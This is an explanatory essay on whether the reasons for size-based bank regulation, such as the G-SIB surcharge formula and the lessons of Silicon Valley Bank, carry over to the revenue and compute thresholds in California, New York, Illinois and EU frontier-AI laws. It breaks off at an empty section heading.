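# Whether the reasons for size-based rules in finance apply to frontier AI developers

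## Proportionality in finance and size thresholds in AI law

Proportionality in financial regulation means matching the burden of a rule, or of its supervision, to the size, complexity or risk of the firm it covers. In most countries, a large multinational bank must submit far more calculations and reports, and undergo far more inspections, than a savings bank with three branches, although both take deposits and can fail. Authorities usually separate larger firms from smaller ones with a size threshold, a measured amount (of assets, say) above which a firm has more duties.

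Since 2024, lawmakers have set similar size thresholds for the companies that build the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois each reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the European Union imposes more duties on companies whose models took the most computation to train. Financial regulators have three main reasons for treating large banks more strictly than small ones. All three depend on facts about banks, and it is an open question how many of those facts hold for AI developers.

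Fernando Restoy's *Proportionality in banking regulation* (2018) traces proportionality to the general legal principle that the state should intervene only as far as its social objective requires. Restoy, then chair of the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, warned that the term means different things in regulation and supervision. In regulation, proportionality reduces firms' costs by giving small or uncomplicated banks lighter rules. In supervision, it saves the authority effort by having examiners spend their time where they see the most risk. A country can have either without the other, so a small bank could be subject to the full rulebook but rarely examined.

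Much of the argument in banking is about the Basel standards, the international rules on how much capital and ready cash a bank must hold. The Basel Committee designed them for large banks that work across borders, but many countries apply them to smaller banks too. *Proportionality in banking regulation* (Castro Carvalho, Hohl and colleagues, 2017) compares how six jurisdictions relax the standards for some banks. Brazil, Japan and Switzerland sort banks into categories and give each category its own set of rules. The EU, the United States and Hong Kong mostly adjust one standard at a time, for instance by letting a bank with a small trading book measure its market risk in a simpler way. Size was a major factor in which banks got lighter treatment, along with their business model and activities.

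Lighter treatment can mean simpler rules or weaker ones, and regulators insist that they want only simpler ones. Castro Carvalho and colleagues concluded that proportionate rules should be "simpler but not necessarily less stringent". In its Core Principles for supervisors, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Proportionality* (2024), the Basel Committee also says that the aim is not to dilute the standards.

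A US rule for small banks shows how a rule can be made simpler without being made weaker. Under the full Basel rules, a bank multiplies each of its assets by a weight for riskiness, adds up the results, and divides its capital (roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses) by the sum. A hypothetical bank might have 6 in capital and 100 in assets, of which 40 is in government bonds weighted at zero and 60 is in loans weighted in full. Its risk-weighted ratio is 6/60, or 10%. Its leverage ratio ignores the weights, so it is 6/100, or 6%, and calculating it requires no judgment about risk. In May 2018 Congress created an option for banks with balance sheets under $10 billion to skip the risk-weighted calculation, provided that they keep a leverage ratio substantially above the Basel minimum. A small bank that uses this option has a simpler calculation but must hold extra capital in exchange,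 a combination that Restoy called promising.

The distinction is less clear in practice than in that example. Restoy noted that proportionality does not normally mean a lower minimum capital ratio for small banks. But some jurisdictions let small banks report less often, and supervisors who receive fewer reports may miss a risk as it builds.

### Three reasons for asking more of large firms

One argument for size-based rules is that the failure of a large firm may do more harm to outsiders. When a firm fails, people other than its owners lose money, credit or worse, a loss economists call a failure externality. The owners do not bear this loss, so they spend too little on preventing it, and rules can make up the shortfall. The argument for size-based rules assumes that the loss to outsiders rises with the size of the firm, and it justifies a higher standard per dollar of business only if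 the loss rises faster than size does. Write L(s) for the loss to outsiders when a firm of size s fails. If L(10) is exactly ten times L(1), then ten small firms, each as likely to fail as one large firm, cause the same expected loss as the large firm. A regulator who looks only at expected loss then has no reason to hold the large firm to a higher standard, but would have one if L(10) were thirty times L(1). The argument also needs a measure of size that tracks L, because a threshold in assets or revenue could miss the firms whose failure would do the most harm.

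Compliance is also cheaper per unit for large firms. If a firm doing s units of business has a fixed compliance cost F and a further cost v for each unit, its total cost is F + vs and its cost per unit is F/s + v, which falls as the firm grows. If a rule takes $2 million a year in staff and software whatever the firm's size, a firm with $20 million in revenue spends 10% of its revenue on the rule, and a firm with $2 billion spends 0.1%. Restoy thought this kind of argument more solid than the others he had heard for sparing small banks. It assumes that the fixed part is a large share of the cost and that the rule provides less protection at a small firm than at a large one. People tend to leave the second premise unstated. Where a small firm could do as much harm as a large one, its higher cost per unit justifies finding it a cheaper way to comply but doesn't justify exempting it.

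Another reason to go by size is that a supervisor has a limited number of examiner-hours and should spend each one where it prevents the most harm. If an hour at a large firm prevents more harm than an hour at a small one, and size is easier to see than risk, then size is a sensible rule of thumb. The Basel Committee's Core Principles do call for more supervisory time at "larger, more complex or riskier banks", though size is only one of those criteria. This argument depends on the one about failure, since an hour at a large firm is worth more mainly because the firm's failure would do more harm. It is also, on its face, an argument about supervision rather than rules. It supports size-based rules only with a further point, which Castro Carvalho and colleagues mention in passing, that narrowing a standard's scope leaves supervisors with less to check.

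### Frontier models and how lawmakers measure them

The AI models these laws address each consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a huge number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations in training is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

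A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. The state laws define it exactly. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days at full speed to do that many. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to.

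Compute does fairly well on two criteria that California has told its Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the law's definitions each year: whether a developer can know before training begins that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. It is less clear how well compute tracks danger. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, objects that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less training, and that newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which the threshold doesn't count. She also points out that no model had crossed the threshold when the Biden administration first used it, in a 2023 executive order. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it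 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, the compute threshold will exclude less and less, and whether a developer is covered will depend more on a revenue threshold.

A developer can keep a trained model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. If it publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost, and the result is called a derivative model. Fine-tuning matters for any rule based on size because it lets a firm that could never afford to train a model with 10^26 operations modify one that another developer has trained at that scale.

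### Who the AI laws cover

The California statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share their main definitions almost word for word. All three use a compute threshold to determine whether a developer is covered and a revenue threshold to determine how extensive its duties are.

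| Law | Covered at all | Owes the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt | The same |
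| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP; no revenue line |

California's act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's and Illinois' acts take effect on 1 January 2027, though large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three acts together already amount to a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey of 22 October, includes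 the same three states. Congress could still change this. A bipartisan House bill, the Great American AI Act, would adopt California's definition of a frontier model, but in late August 2026 it was only a discussion draft. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

As first passed, New York's RAISE Act set a $100 million floor on the cost of training compute and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's output. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators replaced a definition of "large" based on compute with one based on revenue. This moved the test from the model to the firm, and whether the law should consider the firm at all is disputed.

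The European rule has no such test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the presumption begins at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model of that size at tens of millions of euros. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate further models by criteria such as the number of users, which is the closest Article 51 comes to measuring the size of the business. A separate rule covers firms that modify someone else's model.

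"Systemic risk" means something different in the AI Act than it does in banking. In finance, it is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working, so that payments halt, credit becomes unavailable and sound banks fail along with unsound ones. In the AI Act, it means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice narrows this to four kinds: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A single model may be enough for any of these to happen, and none requires a network of connected firms to collapse.

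The American revenue threshold of $500 million matters most to a developer that has crossed the compute threshold but earns less than that. A start-up that raises $2 billion, spends much of it on a training run above 10^26 operations and sells $40 million of services is a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment does not count as revenue. A laboratory of the same size that belongs to a big technology company is large from the start, because its affiliates' revenue counts too. A company that only hosts or builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, a point that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes about New York's law.

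The start-up would still owe a few things in all three states:

- With each new frontier model it must publish a short transparency report, which gives its website, a contact channel, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.
- It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. California allows 15 days, New York and Illinois 72 hours, and all three shorten this to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.
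- It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against safety staff who speak up, while New York's article has no whistleblower section.

Large developers have all of these duties and more. They must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments at each release, and must normally send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally every three months. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither of the other states does.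 New York houses its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and bills large developers for the office's running costs.

The enforcement rules further reduce the burden on smaller developers. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek civil penalties for missing reports and false statements only from large frontier developers, and the National Law Review describes the Illinois penalties the same way. In California, a whistleblower can sue a small frontier developer for retaliation, but the act provides no fine if that developer never files its transparency report.

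By the bankers' distinction, these rules are weaker for small developers, not simpler. A small American bank that skips the risk-weighted calculation holds more capital in exchange, whereas a small frontier developer that skips the safety framework does nothing in exchange. That may be defensible, and California's legislature gave a compliance-cost reason for it in the findings of SB 53: "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the revenue threshold also spares small companies *at* the frontier, and the legislature acknowledged in another finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The statute's instructions to the Department of Technology describe the "large" category as being for "well-resourced" developers, which concerns what a firm can afford rather than how much harm it could do.

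An argument based on what firms can afford does not show that a small developer's failure would harm outsiders less, or that a supervisor would miss little by focusing on other firms. Financial regulators can at least cite a long record of bank failures to defend those claims about banks. Which of the premises also hold for AI developers?

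## Why the failure of a large bank costs outsiders more

The first reason for size-based rules is that a large firm's failure does more harm to outsiders, and the other two reasons depend on it. Central bankers often treat this premise as obvious. In *Is small beautiful?*, a speech she gave as vice-chair of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, Lautenschläger (2017) said it "can generally be assumed" that a small bank's failure poses less risk to the financial system than a big bank's. That is almost certainly true. But a higher standard per dollar would also require harm to grow faster than the bank does, which is less obvious.

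### How the damage spreads

The first outsiders to lose when a bank fails are its creditors, who include depositors, bondholders and counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades). Take a hypothetical bank with 100 in assets and 6 in capital, which owes 94. If the assets are worth only 85, the owners lose their 6 and the creditors are 9 short. Deposit insurance moves some of that loss to the insurance fund but doesn't remove it. A bank ten times as large with the same proportions would leave its creditors 90 short, so this part of the harm is proportional to the size of the balance sheet. The Bank of England's *The case for a more proportionate regulatory regime* bases a common minimum of capital for every bank on harm to creditors, and higher requirements for large banks on spillovers to the rest of the system.

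Forced sales are one such spillover. A failing bank sells assets in a hurry, and a big enough sale lowers their price. Suppose that every $10 billion of a bond sold at once lowers its price by 1%. A bank that sells $10 billion loses $100 million, while one that sells $100 billion lowers the price by 10% and loses $10 billion, a hundred times as much on a sale ten times as large. The bank's creditors bear whatever part of the loss its capital can't absorb.

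Other holders of the bond also lose money, at first only in proportion to the size of the sale. If they own $500 billion of it in total, the small sale costs them $5 billion and the large one $50 billion. However, a bank that holds mostly these bonds and has 6% capital can survive a 1% fall in their price but not a 10% fall. Once it fails, it has to sell as well, and from then on the harm to outsiders also rises more than proportionally with the size of the bank that sold first.

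A failure also interrupts lending and payments. A company whose bank closes must find another lender that understands its business, and it may struggle to pay wages in the meantime. When the bank is small, its competitors can usually take on the customers. Laeven, Ratnovski and Tong (2014), in *Bank Size and Systemic Risk*, an International Monetary Fund study, point out that small banks can't easily take over activities that depend on a large bank's scale, and often rely on large banks for cash. The harm is negligible when a small bank fails, but rises steeply once competitors are too small to fill the gap. It also depends on what the bank does. A mid-sized bank that processes payments for half the industry may be harder to replace than a bigger one that only makes mortgages.

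Depositors at other banks may panic as well. In the United States, the government insures deposits up to $250,000. A company with $2 million in a bank gets everything back if it withdraws early but may lose a lot if it waits, so it has good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, even if the bank could have survived had everyone stayed. After a failure, depositors at similar banks have the most cause to worry. How far a run spreads therefore depends on how many similar banks there are, which the failed bank's balance sheet doesn't show. But Laeven and colleagues consider a panic more likely after a large failure, and they add that each further dollar of a rescue may cost taxpayers more than the last.

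### The Federal Reserve's formula

In 2015 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted a rule requiring extra capital from the eight American banks whose failure would do the most damage. Regulators call these banks global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and the extra capital a surcharge. The Federal Reserve explains its reasoning, which it calls the expected impact framework, in *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*.

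If p is the probability that a bank fails in a given year and L, as before, is the loss to outsiders, the expected loss is p × L. The Fed picks a reference bank, large but not a G-SIB, and aims to make the expected loss from each G-SIB equal to the expected loss from the reference bank:

p(G-SIB) × L(G-SIB) = p(reference) × L(reference)

If the G-SIB's failure would cost five times as much as a reference bank's, its probability of failure must be one fifth of the reference bank's. If the reference bank has a 1% chance of failing each year, the G-SIB's chance must be 0.2%.

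A regulator can't set a probability of failure directly, but it can set capital. To connect the two, the Fed collected the returns of the 50 largest US bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014 and fitted a curve to the worst 5%. On that curve, each extra percentage point of capital, relative to risk-weighted assets, cuts the chance of failure by about 37%. The surcharge that makes the expected losses equal is then

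2.18 × ln(L(G-SIB) / L(reference)) percentage points,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure that costs five times as much, this comes to about 3.5 points. For one that costs 25 times as much it is about 7 points, only double, because every point of capital removes the same fraction of the risk that remains.

L is difficult to measure because too few giant banks have failed, so the Fed uses a score as a stand-in. The basic version gives equal weight to size, connections with other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard the bank would be to replace. A second version drops the last factor and adds reliance on short-term wholesale funding (short-term borrowing, mostly from other financial firms and large investors). The Fed assumed that the failure of a bank with twice the score does twice the damage. It thought this probably understated the harm from the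 largest banks, because forced sales of larger portfolios move prices more and because no component of the score appeared to add progressively less harm as it rose.

Size makes up only a fifth of the basic score, and the other factors can matter a great deal. The Fed estimated that a typical bank with $250 billion in assets would score 23. Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, which each had between $100 billion and $400 billion in assets, scored 149 and 146. Both are custodians, which hold securities for other investors and would be hard to replace.

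The scores also give mixed evidence on whether harm grows faster than assets. A typical $50 billion bank scores 3 in the basic version, so a bank with five times the assets has almost eight times the score. In the second version, the same two banks score 37 and 60, so the score rises much more slowly than assets. This is partly because the Fed measured short-term funding as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and that share need not rise as the bank grows. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a March proposal, would count the dollar amount instead.

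The choice of reference bank affects the surcharge even more. Under the basic score, the formula gives JPMorgan Chase a surcharge of 9.6 to 12.4 percentage points if the reference is a $50 billion bank, but 2.5 to 3.2 if it is a hypothetical bank right at the cut-off for G-SIBs. The Fed chose the cut-off, partly to match international standards. The Fed still gives each G-SIB the larger of its two surcharges, and regulators continue to disagree about the level. The March proposal would lower the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Walker reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (December 2026) that six US banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel standard.

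A deeper problem is that the target itself is stricter for large banks even if harm grows only in proportion to size. Suppose a bank five times as large as the reference bank does exactly five times the damage when it fails. The formula still requires its probability of failure to be one fifth of the reference bank's. The large bank then has the same expected loss as one reference bank, while five reference banks with the same total assets have five times as much. In effect, the Fed would hold each dollar of business at the large bank to a standard five times as strict, although by assumption that dollar is no more dangerous there.

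The difference needs a further justification. Harm might grow faster than size after all, or people might mind one huge loss more than five smaller losses that add up to the same amount. The Fed's paper assumes that society is risk-averse but leaves this out of the calculation. The target of equal expected loss also leaves out the benefits of large banks. If they offer services that small banks can't, the target may be too strict. If size brings no benefit, breaking the banks up would be a better policy than a surcharge.

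### Measuring the effect of size

Laeven and colleagues studied the effect of bank size in the 2007–08 crisis, using 370 listed banks from 52 countries, each with at least $10 billion in assets. They measured a bank's own risk by its stock return from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged −45%. A bank with five times the assets of another returned about 7 percentage points less. But among banks with more than $50 billion in assets, capital predicted returns and size did not.

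The study measured the danger to everyone else using SRISK, the amount of capital, in dollars, that a bank would be expected to lack if US financial stocks fell by 40% in six months. SRISK is based on the idea that a bank does most harm when it runs short of capital at the same time as other banks. Banks with more assets and banks with more subsidiaries had higher SRISK. Thin capital, few deposits and a lot of trading business also raised SRISK more at large banks than at small ones. Trading business did not make a bank's own shares do worse, so a supervisor who looked at each bank alone would have missed that danger.

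These results support size-based rules less than they seem to, because size is part of the SRISK formula. If two banks have the same leverage and their shares behave the same way, but one is ten times as large, its SRISK is also ten times as large. Finding that large banks have more SRISK therefore can't show that they have more per dollar of assets. One estimate, of the effect of higher capital, is also too large to be right, though the direction of the effect may be correct. By that estimate, raising the main capital ratio from 7% to 11% cuts SRISK by $14 billion at a $100 billion bank and by $7 billion at a $10 billion bank, which is 70% of the smaller bank's assets.

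Varotto and Zhao (2018), in *Systemic risk and bank size*, addressed the first of these problems. They studied US and European banks from 2004 to 2012, found that the common indicators of systemic risk mostly tracked size, and standardized them. The adjusted measures were often better at predicting which banks got into trouble in 2007–2009. They also cite Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007, as a smaller bank that still posed a considerable threat to the system.

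Another approach is to measure the effect on the economy. *The Differential Impact of Bank Size on Systemic Risk* (Lorenc and Zhang, 2018) does this with American data going back to 1960. It counts a bank as under stress if it failed or received help from the federal deposit insurer, according to Central Banking's *Researchers explore impact of bank stress on the real economy*. Stress at banks in the top 0.15% by size reduced quarterly GDP growth more than twice as much as stress at banks in the top 0.75%, and more than three times as much as stress at banks in the top 1%. Lost GDP growth is closer to the loss that matters. But banks in the top 0.15% are also far larger than most of the top 1%, so unless the comparison is between equal amounts of failing assets, the ratio could be three even if harm grows no faster than size.

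Investors, at least, seem to think that size itself matters. Antill and Sarkar (2019), in *Is Size Everything?*, used the share prices of large financial firms to estimate the implicit government subsidy that came with size, complexity and interconnection. From 1963 to 2006, only being huge rather than merely big brought a positive subsidy on average. This is evidence about which firms investors expected the government to rescue, not about how much harm a failure would do.

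There is good evidence that a larger bank's failure does more damage in total. The claim that it also does more damage per dollar rests more on reasoning about mechanisms (forced sales, and the lack of anyone big enough to step in) than on measurement.

### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required stricter standards for American bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply some of the standards to companies above $100 billion. The Fed then sorted large banks into four categories in 2019. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, was in the category with the lightest requirements.

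Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023. It had bet that interest rates would stay low and lost heavily when they rose, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank* describes what followed. Regulators closed a second bank, Signature, that weekend, and on 12 March the government promised to protect Silicon Valley Bank's large depositors. First Republic, another regional lender, needed cash from bigger banks as its customers withdrew their money. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote that the contagion "posed systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework" (tailoring is the American word for proportionality).

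The authorities therefore treated the bank as systemic, even though their own rules had placed it well below that level. They may have been right, but nobody can know how much damage the failure would have done without the rescue.

Barr concluded that the line had been too high. In a memo that Sagalow (2023) quotes, he wrote that stronger standards should "apply to a broader set of firms". The original $50 billion line would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, which was well above it. But the Fed concluded in its review, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), that higher requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, though they might not have prevented its failure.

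Another possible conclusion is that size was the wrong thing to measure. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, according to Yeni Safak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse*. A bank of the same size that served ordinary households, whose deposits are mostly under the insurance limit, would have had far fewer customers with a reason to run. Besides using total assets, the Fed moves a bank to a stricter category if it has $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposures, but none of these criteria measures uninsured deposits.

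The choice between the two readings matters because they lead to different rules. Moving the threshold back to $50 billion would bring in many banks with stable, insured deposits, and would still miss a $40 billion bank with funding like Silicon Valley Bank's. A limit on uninsured deposits would catch that bank without affecting the stable ones. The wrong-measure reading better explains why Silicon Valley Bank failed and why the run spread to similar banks. Size probably helps explain the emergency weekend, though. This was the second-biggest bank failure in American history at the time, as Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* notes. A much smaller bank with the same weaknesses would have left the government with less to protect.

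Lighter rules may not have been the main problem. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, said in October 2026 that supervisors had known about the bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks at least nine months before it failed. The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports that supervisors had sent the bank 54 formal demands for improvement since 2019, but none addressed those risks. If supervisors knew about the risks and didn't act on them, a lower threshold might have changed little.

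Restelli and Arrigoni (2023) argue that capital requirements should be uniform across banks, with proportionality reserved mainly for supervision. The Fed, by contrast, plans to update the asset thresholds and then adjust them every five years for inflation and economic growth, which would let banks grow larger before stricter rules apply (The Standard, *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*).

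### When size is a fair measure of harm

Assets are still a reasonable first guess at how much harm a bank could do, but only because of some particular facts about banks.

A bank harms outsiders mainly by becoming insolvent, which means it owes more than it owns. A run can cause this by forcing the bank to sell assets at a loss. Banks can do harm in other ways, such as laundering money, but capital surcharges aren't meant to prevent those. Depositors lose nothing if a bank stays solvent and pays on time, however badly its managers run it. Capital absorbs losses at the owners' expense, which makes insolvency less likely and so protects almost everyone else.

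The bank's liabilities also give a rough measure of the harm. Creditors can't lose more than the bank owes them, so anyone can read the maximum direct loss from its accounts. Indirect losses have no such limit, but they too begin with items on the balance sheet: bonds the bank must sell, loans it can't renew, and deposits customers withdraw. Silicon Valley Bank is only a partial exception. Its total deposits were a poor guide to the danger, but its books also showed the share that was uninsured, which was a better guide and which Fed staff had noticed by March 2022.

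Finally, the harm occurs when and where the bank fails. Its customers find out within days whether they can get their money, and in that time the authorities can guarantee deposits or sell the bank to a competitor. Once they have settled its debts, the failed bank can do no new damage. This is less true of a bank with cross-border business, because some of the loss falls in countries whose authorities have no power over the bank. That is one reason to include cross-border business in the Fed's score.

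## What size and failure mean for an AI developer

A bank fails when it can't pay its debts. An AI developer can also have a business failure, in which it becomes insolvent or its service stops running, but two other kinds of failure would usually matter more to the public. In a safety failure, a model causes harm or helps someone cause it, for example by writing the code for an attack on a power company. In a security failure, someone steals a model's weights or the methods behind it. Only a business failure resembles what bank capital rules exist to prevent, and a developer can have a disastrous safety or security failure even when it is highly profitable.

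The reasons assets are a fair measure of the harm a bank can cause mostly don't apply to AI developers. A developer with $20 billion in cash can compensate more victims, but the cash doesn't prevent someone from stealing its model weights. The harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do and who ends up with it, and neither appears in the developer's accounts. The harm can also continue long after the developer fixes the breach, because the thief still has the weights.

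A safety failure can lead to a business failure. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for at least the next few years a sudden liability of about $20 billion would very plausibly bankrupt the frontier AI start-ups, except possibly Anthropic, which could most easily raise more money. Their assets are mostly intangible, so victims would probably receive only part of what they were owed. The estimate relies on company finances from 2025 and earlier and may no longer hold for the biggest laboratories. Unlike a bank's insolvency, which causes losses to outsiders, an AI developer's insolvency would follow those losses and limit the compensation for them.

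### What insolvency would do to a model

What happens to a bankrupt developer's model depends mostly on who has the weights. If the developer kept them on its own servers, someone must keep paying for chips and electricity or the service stops. Customers then lose access, which is the closest parallel to a bank failure, where borrowers lose their lender. The damage depends on how many customers relied on the model and whether competitors have the capacity to serve them. But unless someone has stolen a copy, any danger from the model itself ends when the service stops.

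If the developer had published the weights, bankruptcy would change much less, because everyone who had downloaded them could keep using them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer that releases its weights, or suffers a leak, can't decommission the systems that others build on them. A solvent developer could still warn users about a flaw or publish a safer version, but after a bankruptcy there may be no one responsible for doing so.

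Weights are also an asset, and creditors will want the money from selling them. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* lists fine-tuned weights among an AI company's most valuable assets, but warns that they may not be transferable without consent or regulatory clearance. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that developers often depend on non-exclusive licences for technology or data, which a bankrupt company may be unable to transfer without the licensor's consent. In four of the US federal appeals circuits, including those that cover California and Delaware, the company may not even be able to keep such a licence for its own use. A court could therefore end up with a model that nobody can lawfully operate as before.

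There is almost no case law on this. Morgan Lewis cites the bankruptcy of Builder.ai's parent company, filed in June 2025, but that case was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims of AI capability.

If a frontier AI developer fails as a business, the sale of its model could also lead to a safety failure. The highest bidder might be a company with no safety staff. Since the state laws cover only developers that train frontier models, a buyer that only runs the purchased weights might have no obligations under them. When a bank fails, the authorities can look for a sound buyer, but ordinary bankruptcy exists mainly to pay creditors.

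### Six measures of size

A regulator can learn little about these failures from a developer's assets, so lawmakers and researchers have proposed other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, suggests judging a measure by when its value can be known, how hard that value is to determine and whether outsiders can check it. Timing matters because a developer can't follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

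| Measure | What it stands in for | When anyone can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After the year ends |
| Spending on AI research | Amount of frontier work the firm does | From budgets beforehand, from accounts afterwards |
| Headcount | Staff available for compliance | At any time |
| Training compute | What the model can do | Roughly, before training starts |
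| Computing power used to run models | Effort per problem, and amount of use | Once the model is running |
| Number of users | How many people depend on the model | After release, and perhaps never for open weights |

Revenue is easy to audit but has the weakest connection to danger. California's legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. These reasons concern cost and politics. Headcount is also weakly connected to danger, and Bommasani and colleagues note that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may be relatively small by that standard.

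Training compute is a more plausible proxy for danger, or at least it used to be. For several years, capability rose fairly predictably with the size of the training run, so regulators could estimate what a model would be able to do before it existed (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains the advantages this gave them). Nearly all of that compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and on reasoning models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

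SB 53 deals with part of this, since its count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That still leaves many questions, such as whether to count the computation of a model that generates another model's training data, or a run that crashes halfway and starts again. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned attempts and any "teacher" model whose output trains a smaller one. They would leave out open resources that the developer got free from someone else, and work done purely to reduce risks to society, so that safety testing doesn't push a developer over the threshold. These rules seem sensible, but somebody has to enforce them, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*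 (2026), none of the regimes it covers has an independent technical way to check a developer's figure.

A single total for the computing power used to run a model would mix up how widely the model is used with how much work it does on each question. A laboratory might use a billion units of computation on a billion easy questions, which is a sign of popularity, or on one very hard question, such as how to break into a particular network, which could be a sign of danger. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass but might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The second model would be below both the European and American thresholds. None of the threshold regimes Ansari reviews imposes a duty based on the computing power used to run a model.

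A regulator can tell from the number of users how many people would suffer if a service stopped or malfunctioned. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies a threshold of 45 million monthly users to online platforms. The number of users is a poor measure of the risk of misuse, since one user can be enough for a catastrophe. Developers of open-weight models may not know how many users they have.

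Any of these thresholds gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, summarizing workshops on how to define frontier AI, took a warning from finance. US institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so many people split large transactions into smaller ones. A developer could likewise divide its research spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. A compute threshold is harder to enforce. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can lower its compute by paying people to write training data, or lower its costs by having machines generate it. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute so that avoiding one doesn't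 avoid both.

### Four hard cases

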